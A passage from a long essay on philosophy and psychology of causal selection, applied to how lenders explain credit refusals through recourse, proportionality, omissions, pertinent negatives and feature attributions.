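The practical case for naming controllable factors is that a refused applicant usually wants credit, and a reason she can act on may help her get it. In 2019 the computer scientists Ustun, Spangher and Liu defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she can act on, such as income but not age. They developed a way to check, for linear models, whether any feasible set of changes would change the decision. Karimi and colleagues later argued that the explanation should recommend actions and not just different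 inputs, because changing one thing in real life can change others.

Suppose the lender that refuses applicants with two points adds a third way to get a point: a card balance above half the card's limit. Ana has never missed a payment, but she has a short history and a high balance, so the lender refuses her. Both facts are but-for causes. She can't quickly lengthen her history, but if she pays down her balance, she will have one point and the lender will accept her. "High balance" is therefore the useful reason to give her. But if paying it down leaves her unable to cover her next bill, she will gain a point for a missed payment and the lender will refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues wanted recommendations to take this kind of knock-on effect into account.

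Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan questioned several assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features for people to change. A feature may not correspond to any clear action. A lender's data may not show which change is easiest, since paying off the same balance can be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. Following the advice may also affect other parts of an applicant's life, and the advice may no longer be correct if the lender changes its model before she reapplies.

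An explanation limited to controllable factors can also mislead people about why the lender made its decision. If it mentions only Ana's balance, she may conclude that the lender refused her for spending too much. Yet the lender would accept someone with the same balance, no missed payments and a long credit history. Ana would not learn that her short history counted against her, so she could not object that the rule disadvantages young people and recent immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history.

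Listing only factors the applicant can control may have another drawback. In Alicke's model, seeing that someone had control makes people more willing to blame them. Such a list is therefore likely to direct blame at the applicant, even when other factors mattered just as much. None of these experiments involved credit refusals, so researchers would need to test this prediction.

The lender could avoid both problems by explaining separately what led to the refusal and what the applicant could do about it. Ana was refused because of a short history and a high balance, and she could reduce the balance. Ben has a short history, a high balance and a missed payment, which gives him three points. Naming his high balance because he can change it would mislead him, since he could pay it off entirely and still be refused with two points. The accurate answer for him is that no change he can make this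 month would be enough.

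## Stability, specificity and proportionality

A lender that decides to tell Ben about his missed payment still has to choose how to describe it. It could name the bill and the date, mention his payment record, or say only that he scored badly. Franklin-Hall treats this as a second kind of selection. People leave out most of the factors an event depended on, and also most of the detail about the factors they name. If a fire broke out in a factory that normally removes oxygen from the air, people would name the oxygen as a cause. But they would say only that there was a substantial amount of it, even if they knew which molecules had fed the fire.

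Three criteria from Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, bear on both choices. As Franklin-Hall (2016) explains in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, the theory counts X as a cause of Y if changing X, without affecting Y by any other route, would change Y in at least some circumstances. Even the oxygen in an ordinary forest passes this weak test, so Woodward uses the criteria to compare the relations that pass. A causal relation is stable if it holds across many circumstances. It is specific if different values of the cause bring about different values of the effect. It is proportional if the description of the cause contains no more and no less detail than the effect depends on.

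### Stability

Stability is the same property as the robustness that helps deliberate acts stand out. A causal relation is more stable when it depends on fewer background conditions. A missed payment is therefore a more stable cause of refusal at the either-fault lender than at the both-faults lender.

Woodward stresses that stability in his sense does not depend on how often the cause occurs. A poison is equally deadly whether people swallow it every day or once a century. Stability therefore differs from normality. Each lender's rule treats the two faults alike, so they are equally stable causes of a refusal, even though missed payments are much rarer.

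Stability and normality can also favor different causes. In Woodward's example, malnutrition does not kill on its own, but it often kills in combination with any one of many infections. Each infection is rarer than malnutrition, so the necessity-sufficiency model selects the infection, and doctors filling in death certificates probably would too. But without that infection, another might have killed the patient, whereas a well-nourished patient would have survived them all. Woodward sees a good case for naming the malnutrition, as some public health researchers would, but he knows of no experiments on which cause people choose.

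There is evidence that people value stability in general. In the first of three experiments in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018), people were more willing to endorse causal and explanatory claims when the relationship was stable, even when its overall strength was the same. For example, suppose one fertilizer makes half of all plants bloom, in sun and shade alike, while another makes every plant bloom in the sun and none in the shade. If half the plants grow in the shade, each fertilizer works on half of them, but only the first has a stable effect.

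The second experiment showed that people were not simply favoring claims that apply to more actual cases. The third suggested that people may see stable relationships as better guides to action, which would give them a practical reason for the preference. However, endorsing a claim is a different task from choosing between two causes of one death, so these results only indirectly support the idea that people would name the malnutrition.

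### Specificity

Suppose a lender sets credit limits of $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 or $8,000 based on which of four income bands an applicant is in, but gives nothing to anyone who fails an identity check. Both factors affect the limit, but income is the more specific cause because changing it can produce any of the four limits, while the identity check only determines whether the applicant gets credit at all.

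Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure this difference with information theory. The measure is the amount of uncertainty about the effect that disappears when we learn how someone has set the cause:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | C).

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the setting of the cause. To calculate uncertainty, we multiply the probability p of each possible outcome by log₂ p, add the results and reverse the sign. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

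If every applicant passes the identity check and we set income at random, with equal odds for each band, the four limits are equally likely. The limit then has 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning the income band removes all of it, so income has a specificity of 2 bits. If we instead keep income in the top band and toss a coin to decide whether the applicant passes the check, the limit is either $8,000 or nothing, so the identity check has a specificity of 1 bit.

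Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity can be calculated only after assigning a probability to each state of the cause. If income is in the top band 97% of the time and in each of the other bands 1% of the time, its specificity falls to 0.24 bits, well below that of the identity check. Stability, by contrast, does not depend on how common the cause is.

A yes-or-no decision has only two possible outcomes, so no feature can have a specificity of more than 1 bit. With the real frequencies of the two faults, the missed payment scores 0.23 bits and the short history 0.05 at the both-faults lender. At the either-fault lender, they score 0.07 and 0.76. Both formal models gave the same order, so specificity adds little to the explanation of a refusal. It is more useful when a model sets a credit limit or an interest rate.

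### Proportionality and the pigeon

The standard example of proportionality comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both "because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" seem true, but the second seems the better explanation, since any shade of red would have had the same effect.

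Woodward's criterion requires a description of the cause to give accurate information about when the effect would and would not happen, and to give only that information. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, shows how "scarlet" can fail either requirement. If it means scarlet as opposed to any other color, it implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at crimson, which is false. If it is one entry in a long list of shades, each marked "peck" or "no peck", everything it implies about the pigeon is true, but the list draws distinctions that make no difference to whether it pecks.

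*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) uses the work of Griffiths and colleagues to measure proportionality as well as specificity. A rough calculation shows how the two connect. Suppose the target is equally likely to be scarlet, crimson, cyan or green. Whether the pigeon pecks is then as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning whether the target is red takes 1 bit of information and removes all of that uncertainty. Learning the exact shade takes 2 bits and removes no more. Learning only whether the target is scarlet removes just 0.31 bits, because a target that isn't scarlet may still be red.

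The ban on extra detail is open to doubt. Blanchard describes a case in which an effect takes the value 6 when its cause is either 3 or 22. "Because the cause was 3" seems no worse than "because the cause was 3 or 22". Woodward (2018) reformulated proportionality in *Explanatory Autonomy* to avoid problems with earlier versions, and according to Blanchard, the new version no longer counts extra distinctions as a fault. An explanation that lists every shade is then as good as one that mentions only red, though one that contrasts scarlet with everything else is still worse.

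### Scarlet, red, or anything that makes a pigeon peck

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality, as Woodward first defined it, does not favor red over scarlet. Suppose we compare scarlet only with cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so every change in the cause changes the effect. This comparison meets both parts of the criterion as well as a comparison of red with non-red does.

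We could rule it out by also requiring the explanation to cover every way the effect could have occurred or failed to occur. Red against non-red is then the better explanation, because it covers all the colors. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. "It saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a shock" covers still more cases, so it meets the stricter requirement better, although it hardly tells us what happened. By the same reasoning, an ecologist should explain a shortage of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake" rather than by a rise in the number of foxes.

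Stability doesn't solve this problem, because we can make the long list stable by adding to it. As it stands, the list depends on more background conditions than "red" does, since the pigeon needs light to see the target and may need moving air to smell the food. If we write those conditions into the list (red in good light, or food in moving air, and so on), it no longer needs any background conditions. It is then as stable as a law of physics, but even less informative about what happened.

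Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward needs to restrict which variables an explanation can use. One option is to allow only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world, though she suspects that philosophers would just copy these from the variables scientists use. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. Her own earlier account treats the choice of cause and the choice of detail as one problem. On that account, the best explanation is the one that makes the outcome most stable relative to how many possibilities it excludes.

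Blanchard gives the best reply on Woodward's behalf, which is that the long list lacks information that "red" provides. Someone who learns that the pigeon pecked because the target was red learns that changing the color alone would have prevented it. Someone who learns only that an item on the list occurred does not know this, because the item might have been the tickling. Replacing "scarlet rather than cyan" with "red rather than non-red" loses no such information, since cyan is one way of being non-red. If explanations should identify changes that would have altered the outcome, we can prefer red to scarlet without preferring the list to red.

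The either-fault lender is a good test because "at least one fault" covers every refusal it issues. Blanchard's reply works well for an applicant with a missed payment and a long history. She learns from "missed payment" that a clean record would have got her the credit, which she could not learn from "at least one fault". For an applicant with both faults, whom the lender would have refused even without the missed payment, Blanchard makes a weaker claim, that paying on time would have made a difference if her history had been long. She could not learn even this from "at least one fault", but it is also less useful to her.

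His reply also doesn't fully settle which variables to choose. The list fails because it combines things that can vary independently, such as color and tickling. But "missed payment" also does this, since people can miss a card payment without missing a phone bill.

### How much detail to give an applicant

Suppose Dana has a long credit history but missed three payments in 2025, and the either-fault lender refuses her. It could give any of these reasons:

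- "Three payments missed in 2025" is accurate but too detailed. Dana may conclude that two would have been acceptable.
- "Poor payment record" is closer, but does not tell her that a single missed payment was enough.
- "Low score" is too broad, because a short history would also have lowered her score.

The proportional reason is "at least one missed payment". A lender that tolerates two missed payments but not three should say "more than two". If a lender's interest rate rises with every missed payment, the exact number matters. The right amount of detail depends on the lender's rule and the outcome it is explaining.

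The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, addressed overly broad reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

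The CFPB's requirement for "specific" reasons is closer to proportionality than to Woodward's specificity. Its examples of inadequate reasons fail in different ways. "Purchasing history" describes the right factor too broadly, whereas "insufficient projected income" replaces the factor the algorithm used with something the lender inferred from it.

The CFPB now marks the circular as archived on its website. The circular was a statement of policy and imposed no legal requirements. Archiving it therefore does not by itself end the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B.

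Feature attributions are only as detailed as the inputs a model's builders chose. If a lender's model uses a credit score from another company, the attribution can't be more specific than "low score". The choice of inputs can also change which reason comes first. Suppose a model deducts 10 points for each missed payment and 20 for a short credit history. An applicant with a short history has missed one payment each on a card, a phone bill and an electricity bill. Compared with someone who has neither fault, she loses 30 points for missed payments and 20 for her short history, so missed payments come first. If the builders had given each type of bill its own input, the attribution would list three separate deductions of 10 points, and the short history would come first, even though her score and the lender's decision would be the same.

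The lender could add the three contributions together again, which is valid here because the deductions are additive, but someone has to decide which inputs to group. Grouping all three bills as "missed payments" gives 30 points, while grouping only the phone and electricity bills as "missed household bills" gives 20, the same as the short history. The requirement to report the factors that the lender scored does not determine which grouping to use, because both groupings consist of factors that it scored.

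## Absences and omissions as causes

Many applicants are refused because they lack something, such as savings or a long credit history. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything, and they often use a story about a houseplant to argue the point. In Bebb and Beebee's version, Jon goes on holiday and his neighbor Jack promises to water his plant on Wednesday. Jack forgets and watches television. The Queen, who has no idea that Jon or his plant exists, also spends the day watching television. The plant dies. It would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it.

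Most people would presumably say that Jack's failure caused the death and that the Queen's did not. The but-for test can't separate them. If passing it makes Jack's omission a cause, the Queen's omission is a cause too, and so is everyone else's. Absences that involve no person also pass the test. Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, points out that some neglected orchids would also have survived if the roof above them had leaked, or if a cow had got into the house and flicked water at them with its tail.

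### None, some or all

Beebee herself holds that no omission causes anything, because she takes causation to be a relation between events, and an omission is the absence of an event. But she accepts that the plant died because Jack didn't water it. On her view, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and we can do that without naming a cause, as when we say that Kennedy died because somebody shot him. From the sentence about Jack, we learn that he never watered the plant and that it would have survived if he had. It is just as true that the plant died because the Queen didn't water it. The only problem with saying so is that it would mislead someone who wanted to know whom to blame.

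McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, rejects both the view that omissions cause nothing and the view that they cause far more than common sense allows. She concludes that causation itself has a normative component. Under her 2005 definition, an omission causes an outcome if the missing act would have been a normal way to prevent it. For example, Jack's watering a plant would have been a normal way to prevent its death because he had promised to water it, but the Queen's coming to water it would not have been.

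David Lewis accepted every cause on the list, including both omissions, because he wanted a concept of causation that does not discriminate among causes. He did not explain why people mention only a few.

Beebee agrees that what people say about omissions depends on norms, but denies that norms determine what caused what. Suppose Flora waters her neighbor's orchids every day, and always gives up such favors after about a month. When she stops after thirty days and the orchids die, her omission is abnormal compared with the week before but normal compared with her other favors. On a view like McGrath's, whether she caused their death would depend on which comparison we choose.

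Machines pose a problem for Beebee's view. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, describes a revolver in which a small catch, the sear, holds back the hammer. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, so the trigger fires the gun only through the absence of anything blocking the hammer. Anyone who denies that absences are causes will find it hard to say how pulling the trigger causes the shot.

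The same revolver is a counterexample to the claim that only abnormal absences are causes, because the sear is supposed to release the hammer. McGrath's definition fits this case, since a cocked gun normally doesn't fire because the sear stays in place. But in some revolvers, one trigger pull both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear in such a gun could prevent a shot only by malfunctioning, so it is not a normal preventer, yet its release still seems to cause the shot.

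The necessity-sufficiency model can separate Jack from the Queen without any special rule for omissions. Suppose people imagine Jack keeping his promise nine times out of ten and the Queen practically never watering the plant. Each failure was necessary for the death. Jack's failure would also have been sufficient, because nobody else was likely to step in, but the Queen's would have been sufficient only if Jack failed too. The scores are

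Jack's failure: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

the Queen's failure: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

If Jack never kept a promise and people imagined him accordingly, both failures would score 1. So in the model, the promise itself, not just Jack's record, must affect what people imagine. Beebee makes a similar point about a man who ignores his dog's eye disease until the dog goes blind. We would single out his omission even if he had always neglected the dog.

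### Asking people about omissions

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, tested whether people deny that an ordinary omission is a cause or just rate it lower. In one experiment, 65 people read about a machine that breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate puts oil in it. When only Janet was supposed to add the oil, 96% agreed that her omission caused the breakdown, and 21% agreed that Kate's did. When Kate was the backup, the figures were 95% for Janet and 92% for Kate.

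This counts against the view that people regard all such omissions as causes but don't mention most of them, because most people said no when asked directly about Kate. The results also show that people will accept two omissions as causes of one breakdown. The breakdown needed both women to do nothing, so the earlier work on supersession suggests that Janet should have seemed less of a cause when Kate was also at fault. The answers showed hardly any sign of this, but a yes-or-no question that almost everyone answers "yes" would hide a small drop in how much of a cause Janet seemed.

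People might have thought the question was about accountability. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave 136 people a memory test. Participants read that Kate "allowed" a machine to break down by not putting oil in it, and later had to recall the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48% when she had no duty. The difference supports the view that norms influence causal judgments. But nearly half made this mistake even when Kate had done nothing wrong, which fits badly with the idea that people don't see a normal omission as a cause.

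Henne and colleagues also tested Beebee's suggestion that people confuse causing with explaining. They asked some of 148 students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and others whether the machine broke down because of it. The average answers were almost identical, at 10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale, as we would expect if people do confuse the two. But students who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were no less willing to call the omission a cause, which is evidence against Beebee. The researchers acknowledge that this negative result doesn't refute her.

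### Stopping someone who would have stopped it

Sometimes a person brings about an absence. For example, Mike knocks a bottle in a bar, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack so that he misses. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill. Lombrozo's story about the stereo, in which Carol stops Bob from pulling out the cord, has the same structure. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually say that Mike was more of a cause. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that people look for a physical connection between cause and effect.

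O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025), in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, tested a different explanation. Peter's push usually decides whether the bottle spills if Jack catches nine falling bottles out of ten, but it usually makes no difference if he catches only one in ten. People who think about alternatives should therefore rate Peter higher as a cause when Jack was likely to catch the bottle, even though he never did. The researchers divided 626 people into three groups. One group read that Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily reach the bottle, and another that he was slow and could hardly reach it. The third, for comparison with earlier studies, read only that the bottle was within his reach and that Peter bumped into him by accident. Each person rated either Mike or Peter from 0 to 1. Mike scored 0.80 and Peter 0.53 when the catch was unlikely,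 and the gap narrowed to 0.69 and 0.60 when it was likely.

A second experiment, with 2,086 people, used five new stories. In one, paperwork always tires James, and a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. In four of the stories, people favored the person or event that did the blocking if the thing blocked was routine, as when James drank coffee every day. If it was unusual, the results varied widely, with people strongly favoring the blocker in one story and the original cause in another. Both formal models could reproduce this variation, but only after the researchers had estimated from the ratings how normal each event seemed, so the close fit is weak support. The effect of the catch is stronger evidence, because Jack never touched the bottle and a theory that considers only actual physical connections can't explain why his skill would matter.

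The same structure can arise in lending. Suppose a loan officer normally approves applicants whose only fault is a short credit history, but a software error keeps one file from reaching her and the application is refused. The refusal depended on both the short history and the error. The applicant will probably blame the error if the officer usually reviews every file, but the short history will seem the better explanation if she rarely reviews any. A feature attribution would mention only the short history in either case.

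### Four ways for credit history to be absent

An absence in a credit decision can be a true zero, such as no savings or no past borrowing. It can also be a missing record, a value the system filled in, or a fact that isn't one of the model's inputs. For example, suppose four people with clean payment records apply to the either-fault lender, which counts any credit history under three years as short.

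| Applicant | What the model receives | What would have led to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Erin has never borrowed | 0 months | three years of borrowing |
| Farid has had a credit card for ten years, but the credit bureau can't find his file | "no record", which counts as short | finding the file |
| Gwen has borrowed for twelve years, but her file has no start date | the median applicant's history, which the software fills in | adding the date |
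| Hugo has never borrowed, but has paid his rent on time for ten years | 0 months, and nothing about rent | a model that counted rent |

Gwen's history was filled in with the median, which is short because 60% of applicants have short histories. If an attribution compares each score with the average applicant's, history contributes +0.4 for all four people (1 minus the average of 0.6). The lender could then give each of them the reason "insufficient credit history", which is true of Erin but false of Gwen. Farid has plenty of history that the lender has not seen.

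The lender could distinguish the first three cases by recording whether each value was observed, missing or filled in, and using that status as a separate input. It would also need to choose the reference applicant carefully. If that applicant had zero months of history, Erin's zero would contribute nothing, even though it is the reason she was refused. These changes wouldn't help Hugo, because his rent isn't an input and so gets no attribution score. An attribution also can't show whether the lender considered rent and left it out or never thought of it.

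### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used an idea from medicine to develop a method for including absences in explanations. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, which must be absent for the diagnosis to hold. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence is enough to support the diagnosis.

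To find pertinent negatives, the method searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change the model's classification. It may add features but not remove any, and it can include a penalty for unrealistic results. For an image of a handwritten 3, it found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would change the classification to 5, so the image is classified as a 3 partly because that line is absent.

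The researchers also applied the method to a model that sorts a company's invoices by fraud risk. They asked experts about 45 of the invoices, and the experts accepted the pertinent negatives about 95% of the time. For one medium-risk invoice, from a registered vendor selling a risky type of goods, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. The experts' approval is encouraging but limited evidence, because the sample was small, no rival method produced pertinent negatives for comparison, and experts can find a reason sensible without knowing whether it would help anyone else.

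To use the method, someone must first decide which value of each feature counts as absence, as black did in the images. If a lender's model receives months of history, the three years that Erin lacks are a pertinent negative for her refusal. If it receives "short history: yes" instead, her refusal depends on a feature that is present, and no addition would get her accepted. The method would also treat Gwen's filled-in value as a fact about her, and its explanations could never include Hugo's rent.

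*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020), a direct follow-up to *Explanations based on the Missing*, argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, so existing methods for finding counterfactuals can also find pertinent negatives. If so, pertinent negatives are more a way of reporting a change that would have altered the decision than a separate kind of explanation.

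### Which absence to mention

One way to choose among an unlimited number of absences is to pick the smallest addition. Beebee considered a related standard, under which an omission matters only if the missing event could have happened without much else being different. She objected that any cutoff for "much" would be arbitrary. Ranking additions by size needs no cutoff, so it avoids that objection. But Dhurandhar and colleagues note that when two classes are very different, there are likely to be so many pertinent negatives that they overwhelm the user. Size is also a poor guide to what has gone wrong. For example, the smallest addition that would get Farid accepted is three years of history, but he already has ten.

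A norm is a better guide to which absences to mention. A complete and accurate file would contain Farid's credit card and Gwen's start date, so their absence is worth mentioning, much as Jack's omission is. The revolver example matters less for this purpose than for a theory of causation. Someone checking how a lender's model works may need to hear about normal absences, just as a gunsmith needs to know about the sear, but a refused applicant more often needs to know what should have been in the file and wasn't.

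Hugo's case is harder because people may disagree about the norm. If no lender considers rent, this lender's failure to ask about it resembles the Queen's failure to water the plant. If the lender's own policy says that rent should count, the failure resembles Jack's, and Hugo should hear about it, even though his file and the model are the same in both cases.

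## Whether selection is objective or pragmatic

People will probably be readier to say that ignoring Hugo's rent caused his refusal if the lender's own policy was to count rent. It seems odd that a sentence in a policy document could change what caused the refusal, but that follows from three plausible claims:

1. When people say that one factor caused an outcome and another did not, they are applying their ordinary concept of causation.
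2. What they say is generally true.
3. What they say depends on norms, that is, on what usually happens or what ought to happen.

If all three are true, norms partly determine what causes what. Bebb and Beebee examine this threat to the view that causation is a natural relation, which holds regardless of anyone's interests, like the order in which two events occur. On that view, the concept of causation is egalitarian, meaning that every factor an outcome depended on is equally a cause of it. The dispute has practical consequences. For example, a court may want to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it considers whether the defendant is liable. This is difficult if the causal question already includes a judgment about what the defendant should have done.

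The Venusians with the telescope show that the problem isn't limited to moral and legal norms. They would blame the forest fire on oxygen, which is scarce on Venus, while rangers on Earth blame the lightning. Both groups are watching the same fire and may agree on all the physics. If both are right about what caused it and what did not, the cause of a fire depends on who is asking. (Nobody has tested the prediction, for lack of Venusians.)

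### Lewis's refusal

Lewis declined to explain selection. In 1973 he wrote that people may single out causes that are abnormal, under human control, or good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about, and added, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". He wanted to know what makes something one of the causes, which he considered a prior question.

There is a good case for this order. Woodward points out that research on selection starts with several factors that all contributed to an outcome and asks why people prefer one of them. That question makes little sense without a notion of contributing that doesn't depend on the preference.

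But the existence of an egalitarian notion doesn't show that people ordinarily mean it by "cause". Bebb and Beebee think Lewis believed they do, because his method was to analyse ordinary concepts and assume that ordinary opinions are mostly correct. If so, he needs another explanation of why people deny that the assistant who took a pen caused the receptionist's problem.

### The cause worth mentioning

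One explanation is that people don't always say what they believe. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. If a driver who is out of petrol asks for the nearest petrol station, and you direct them to one you know is closed, you have said something true but misleading. Similarly, "the assistant caused the problem" may be true but suggest that the assistant did something wrong. On this pragmatic view, people select the cause worth mentioning, and their answers don't express their concept of causation. The rangers and the Venusians then agree about the causes of the fire and disagree only about which one is worth mentioning.

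Bebb and Beebee argue that most experiments cannot test this view. Some experimenters ask for "the primary cause", which invites participants to choose one even if they think there were several. Others make participants pick one option from a list, so they cannot say that all of the options were causes. Even a participant who rates a single statement, such as "the assistant caused the problem", may disagree with it to avoid implying that the assistant was at fault.

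One proposal is to show people all the factors together, ask whether each was "a cause", and let them answer that all of them were. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could say that it happened because both had logged on, over 90% did. This favors the pragmatic view, although people who choose "both" may only mean that the two logins together caused the deletion, not that each login was a cause. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman compares this to two people who surround a tree by holding hands, though neither surrounds it alone.

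Other results are harder for the pragmatic view to explain. Randolph Clarke and colleagues asked whether Greta, who had broken no rule, was "one of the causes" of a collision with a driver who ran a red light. They told some participants that many things had caused the collision, and that it would not have happened if Greta had not driven into the intersection. These reminders made no difference, and only 38% of participants agreed even slightly that she was a cause. But participants judged her on her own, so some may still have wanted to avoid implying she was at fault.

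Knobe and Fraser tried a more direct test in 2008. They described a conversation in which it would be natural to mention the person who had followed the rules, then asked participants what a witness should say and what the witness actually believed. Participants thought it appropriate to name the rule-follower, but they rated the rule-breaker much higher when asked what the witness believed. If this result is reliable, norms affect what people believe about causes as well as what they say about them. Bebb and Beebee consider it a problem for the egalitarian, but the study was very small and they know of no wider use of the method.

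### Selection as a mistake

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer keep norms out of causation in another way. They accept that people believe the causal claims they make, but argue that those claims are wrong. They agree with Hitchcock and Knobe that people think more readily of normal alternatives, and that this shapes which causes people select. But relying on whatever comes to mind also distorts judgments of probability, so Blanchard and Schaffer consider its effect on causal judgments a bias too, while Hitchcock and Knobe consider it a proper use of the concept of causation. Since the two sides agree about the psychology, learning more about how selection works may not settle which is right.

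Inconsistent answers are better evidence of error, as when people stopped blaming Mark for a missing green cap once they saw the two versions side by side. Samland and Waldmann found another inconsistency with a story about a gardener who forbids his assistants, Alex and Benni, to use one of two insecticides because he has read that the combination can kill plants. Alex uses the permitted one, Benni uses the forbidden one, and some plants dry up. Participants who read a description of what happened rated Benni as more of a cause than Alex. Others saw slides showing that neither chemical did harm alone and that the plants dried up when both were used, and they rated the two men about equally.

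Bebb and Beebee conclude that one group must be wrong, because both judged the same situation. But the experiment doesn't show which one, and it tested only a rule about what people may do. In Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, participants also learned by watching, and they still favored the less usual cause when the outcome required both causes. Direct experience may weaken the influence of prohibitions but not that of frequency.

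### Norms as part of causation

Hitchcock and Knobe accept that norms help determine what counts as a cause, and argue that this makes the concept of a cause useful. People identify causes partly to find out where to intervene. If a department wants to avoid running out of pens, it should get professors to obey the rule rather than stop assistants from taking pens, which the rule allows. Calling the professor the cause therefore directs attention to the behavior that needs to change.

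Halpern and Hitchcock built a similar idea into their formal definition of causation. They rank each factor by the most normal situation that shows the outcome depended on it. For the professor, this is a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, which breaks no rule. For the assistant, it is one in which only the professor takes a pen, which breaks a rule, so the professor ranks higher.

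The main difficulty is that whether an event is normal depends on what we choose to compare it with. In an example from Bebb and Beebee, Jane eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten, but always goes out when a colleague invites her. Today she accepts an invitation. Her absence from her desk is unusual for a weekday but usual for a day with an invitation. If normality is part of causation, we need to know which comparison is correct before we can say whether her absence caused anything.

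Contrastive theories of causation, such as Schaffer's, put the comparison into the causal claim. Suppose that 20 mg of a poison is fatal and an assassin uses 25 mg. Using 25 mg rather than none caused the death, but using 25 mg rather than 20 mg did not. Both statements are true whoever says them, and the context determines only which contrast a speaker means by "the dose caused the death". This keeps causation independent of human interests, but it can't explain why people select the professor rather than the assistant, because the obvious contrast in both cases is not taking a pen.

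Hitchcock and Knobe also accept that an egalitarian notion of causation is entirely appropriate for describing causal structure, meaning how each variable depends on the others. So even on their view, some facts about the pens don't depend on norms, and part of the dispute is over whether those facts or the selective judgments should be called "causation".

### Several questions about one outcome

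Woodward rejects the assumption that there must be a single concept of causation that either includes norms or doesn't. He thinks people ask many different causal questions. For example, losing a job can lead to a credit refusal both by lowering someone's income and by making them miss payments. We can ask about the total effect of the job loss, or about its effect through income alone. These questions can have different correct answers.

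Some causal questions have nothing to do with normality. The force between two electric charges, for example, doesn't depend on how often such charges occur. So even if norms properly influence which cause people select, they needn't influence every causal judgment. Woodward grants that selection depends on human interests, because interests determine which question someone asks, but an answer to that question can still be objectively right or wrong. On this view, the rangers and the Venusians could both be right because they are answering different questions.

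This reply is only as good as the purposes it relies on. Woodward discusses three candidate purposes, and the most popular is finding the best intervention. To start a fire in a forest full of dry leaves, it makes sense to bring a match rather than more leaves. If two common conditions were each enough to cause a death, preventing the more common one would save more lives. These choices match the usual pattern, in which people select the abnormal cause when both causes are needed and the normal cause when either is enough.

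Another purpose is attribution, or finding the likely source of an outcome. Woodward credits this proposal to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. A doctor who sees symptoms that either of two diseases would produce should suspect the more common one. People may reason the same way even when they know both causes were present. When an outcome needed both causes, it makes no sense to attribute it to one of them, so people would have to think instead about what usually prevents the outcome.

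People may also want causes that generalise to many circumstances, and malnutrition does so more than any single infection. Improving a patient's nutrition is probably a better way to prevent a death than guarding against each infection separately. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people select the infection. Woodward would say that people who do so should reconsider, and that advice would make little sense if selection were arbitrary.

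The three purposes can favor different causes. Suppose that 20% of people catch one disease, which kills a tenth of them, and 1% catch another, which kills everyone who catches it. An unexplained death is twice as likely to come from the common disease, but the rare disease more reliably causes death. If only the rare disease has a vaccine, it is also the better target for intervention.

The same calculations are possible for the two lenders, where 10% of applicants have a missed payment and 60% have a short history.

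| Purpose | Both-faults lender | Either-fault lender |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent future refusals | no preference: removing either fault would prevent all refusals | short history: removing it would cut refusals by 54 points, against 4 for missed payments |
| Guess why someone was refused without seeing the file | no preference: everyone refused has both faults | short history: 94% of those refused have one, while 16% have a missed payment |
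| Find the cause that generalises best | no preference: each fault needs the other | no preference: each fault is always enough |

None of these purposes gives a reason to select the missed payment at the both-faults lender, although people probably would select it. It is the better choice if the purpose is to know what would turn an acceptance into a refusal. If every applicant missed a payment, refusals at that lender would rise by 54 points, but if every applicant had a short history, they would rise by only 4. This is more useful to someone with a short history and a clean record, who should keep paying on time, than to an applicant who has already been refused. The usual pattern of selection may therefore serve purposes that people often have, but not hers.

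### An objective standard for explanations

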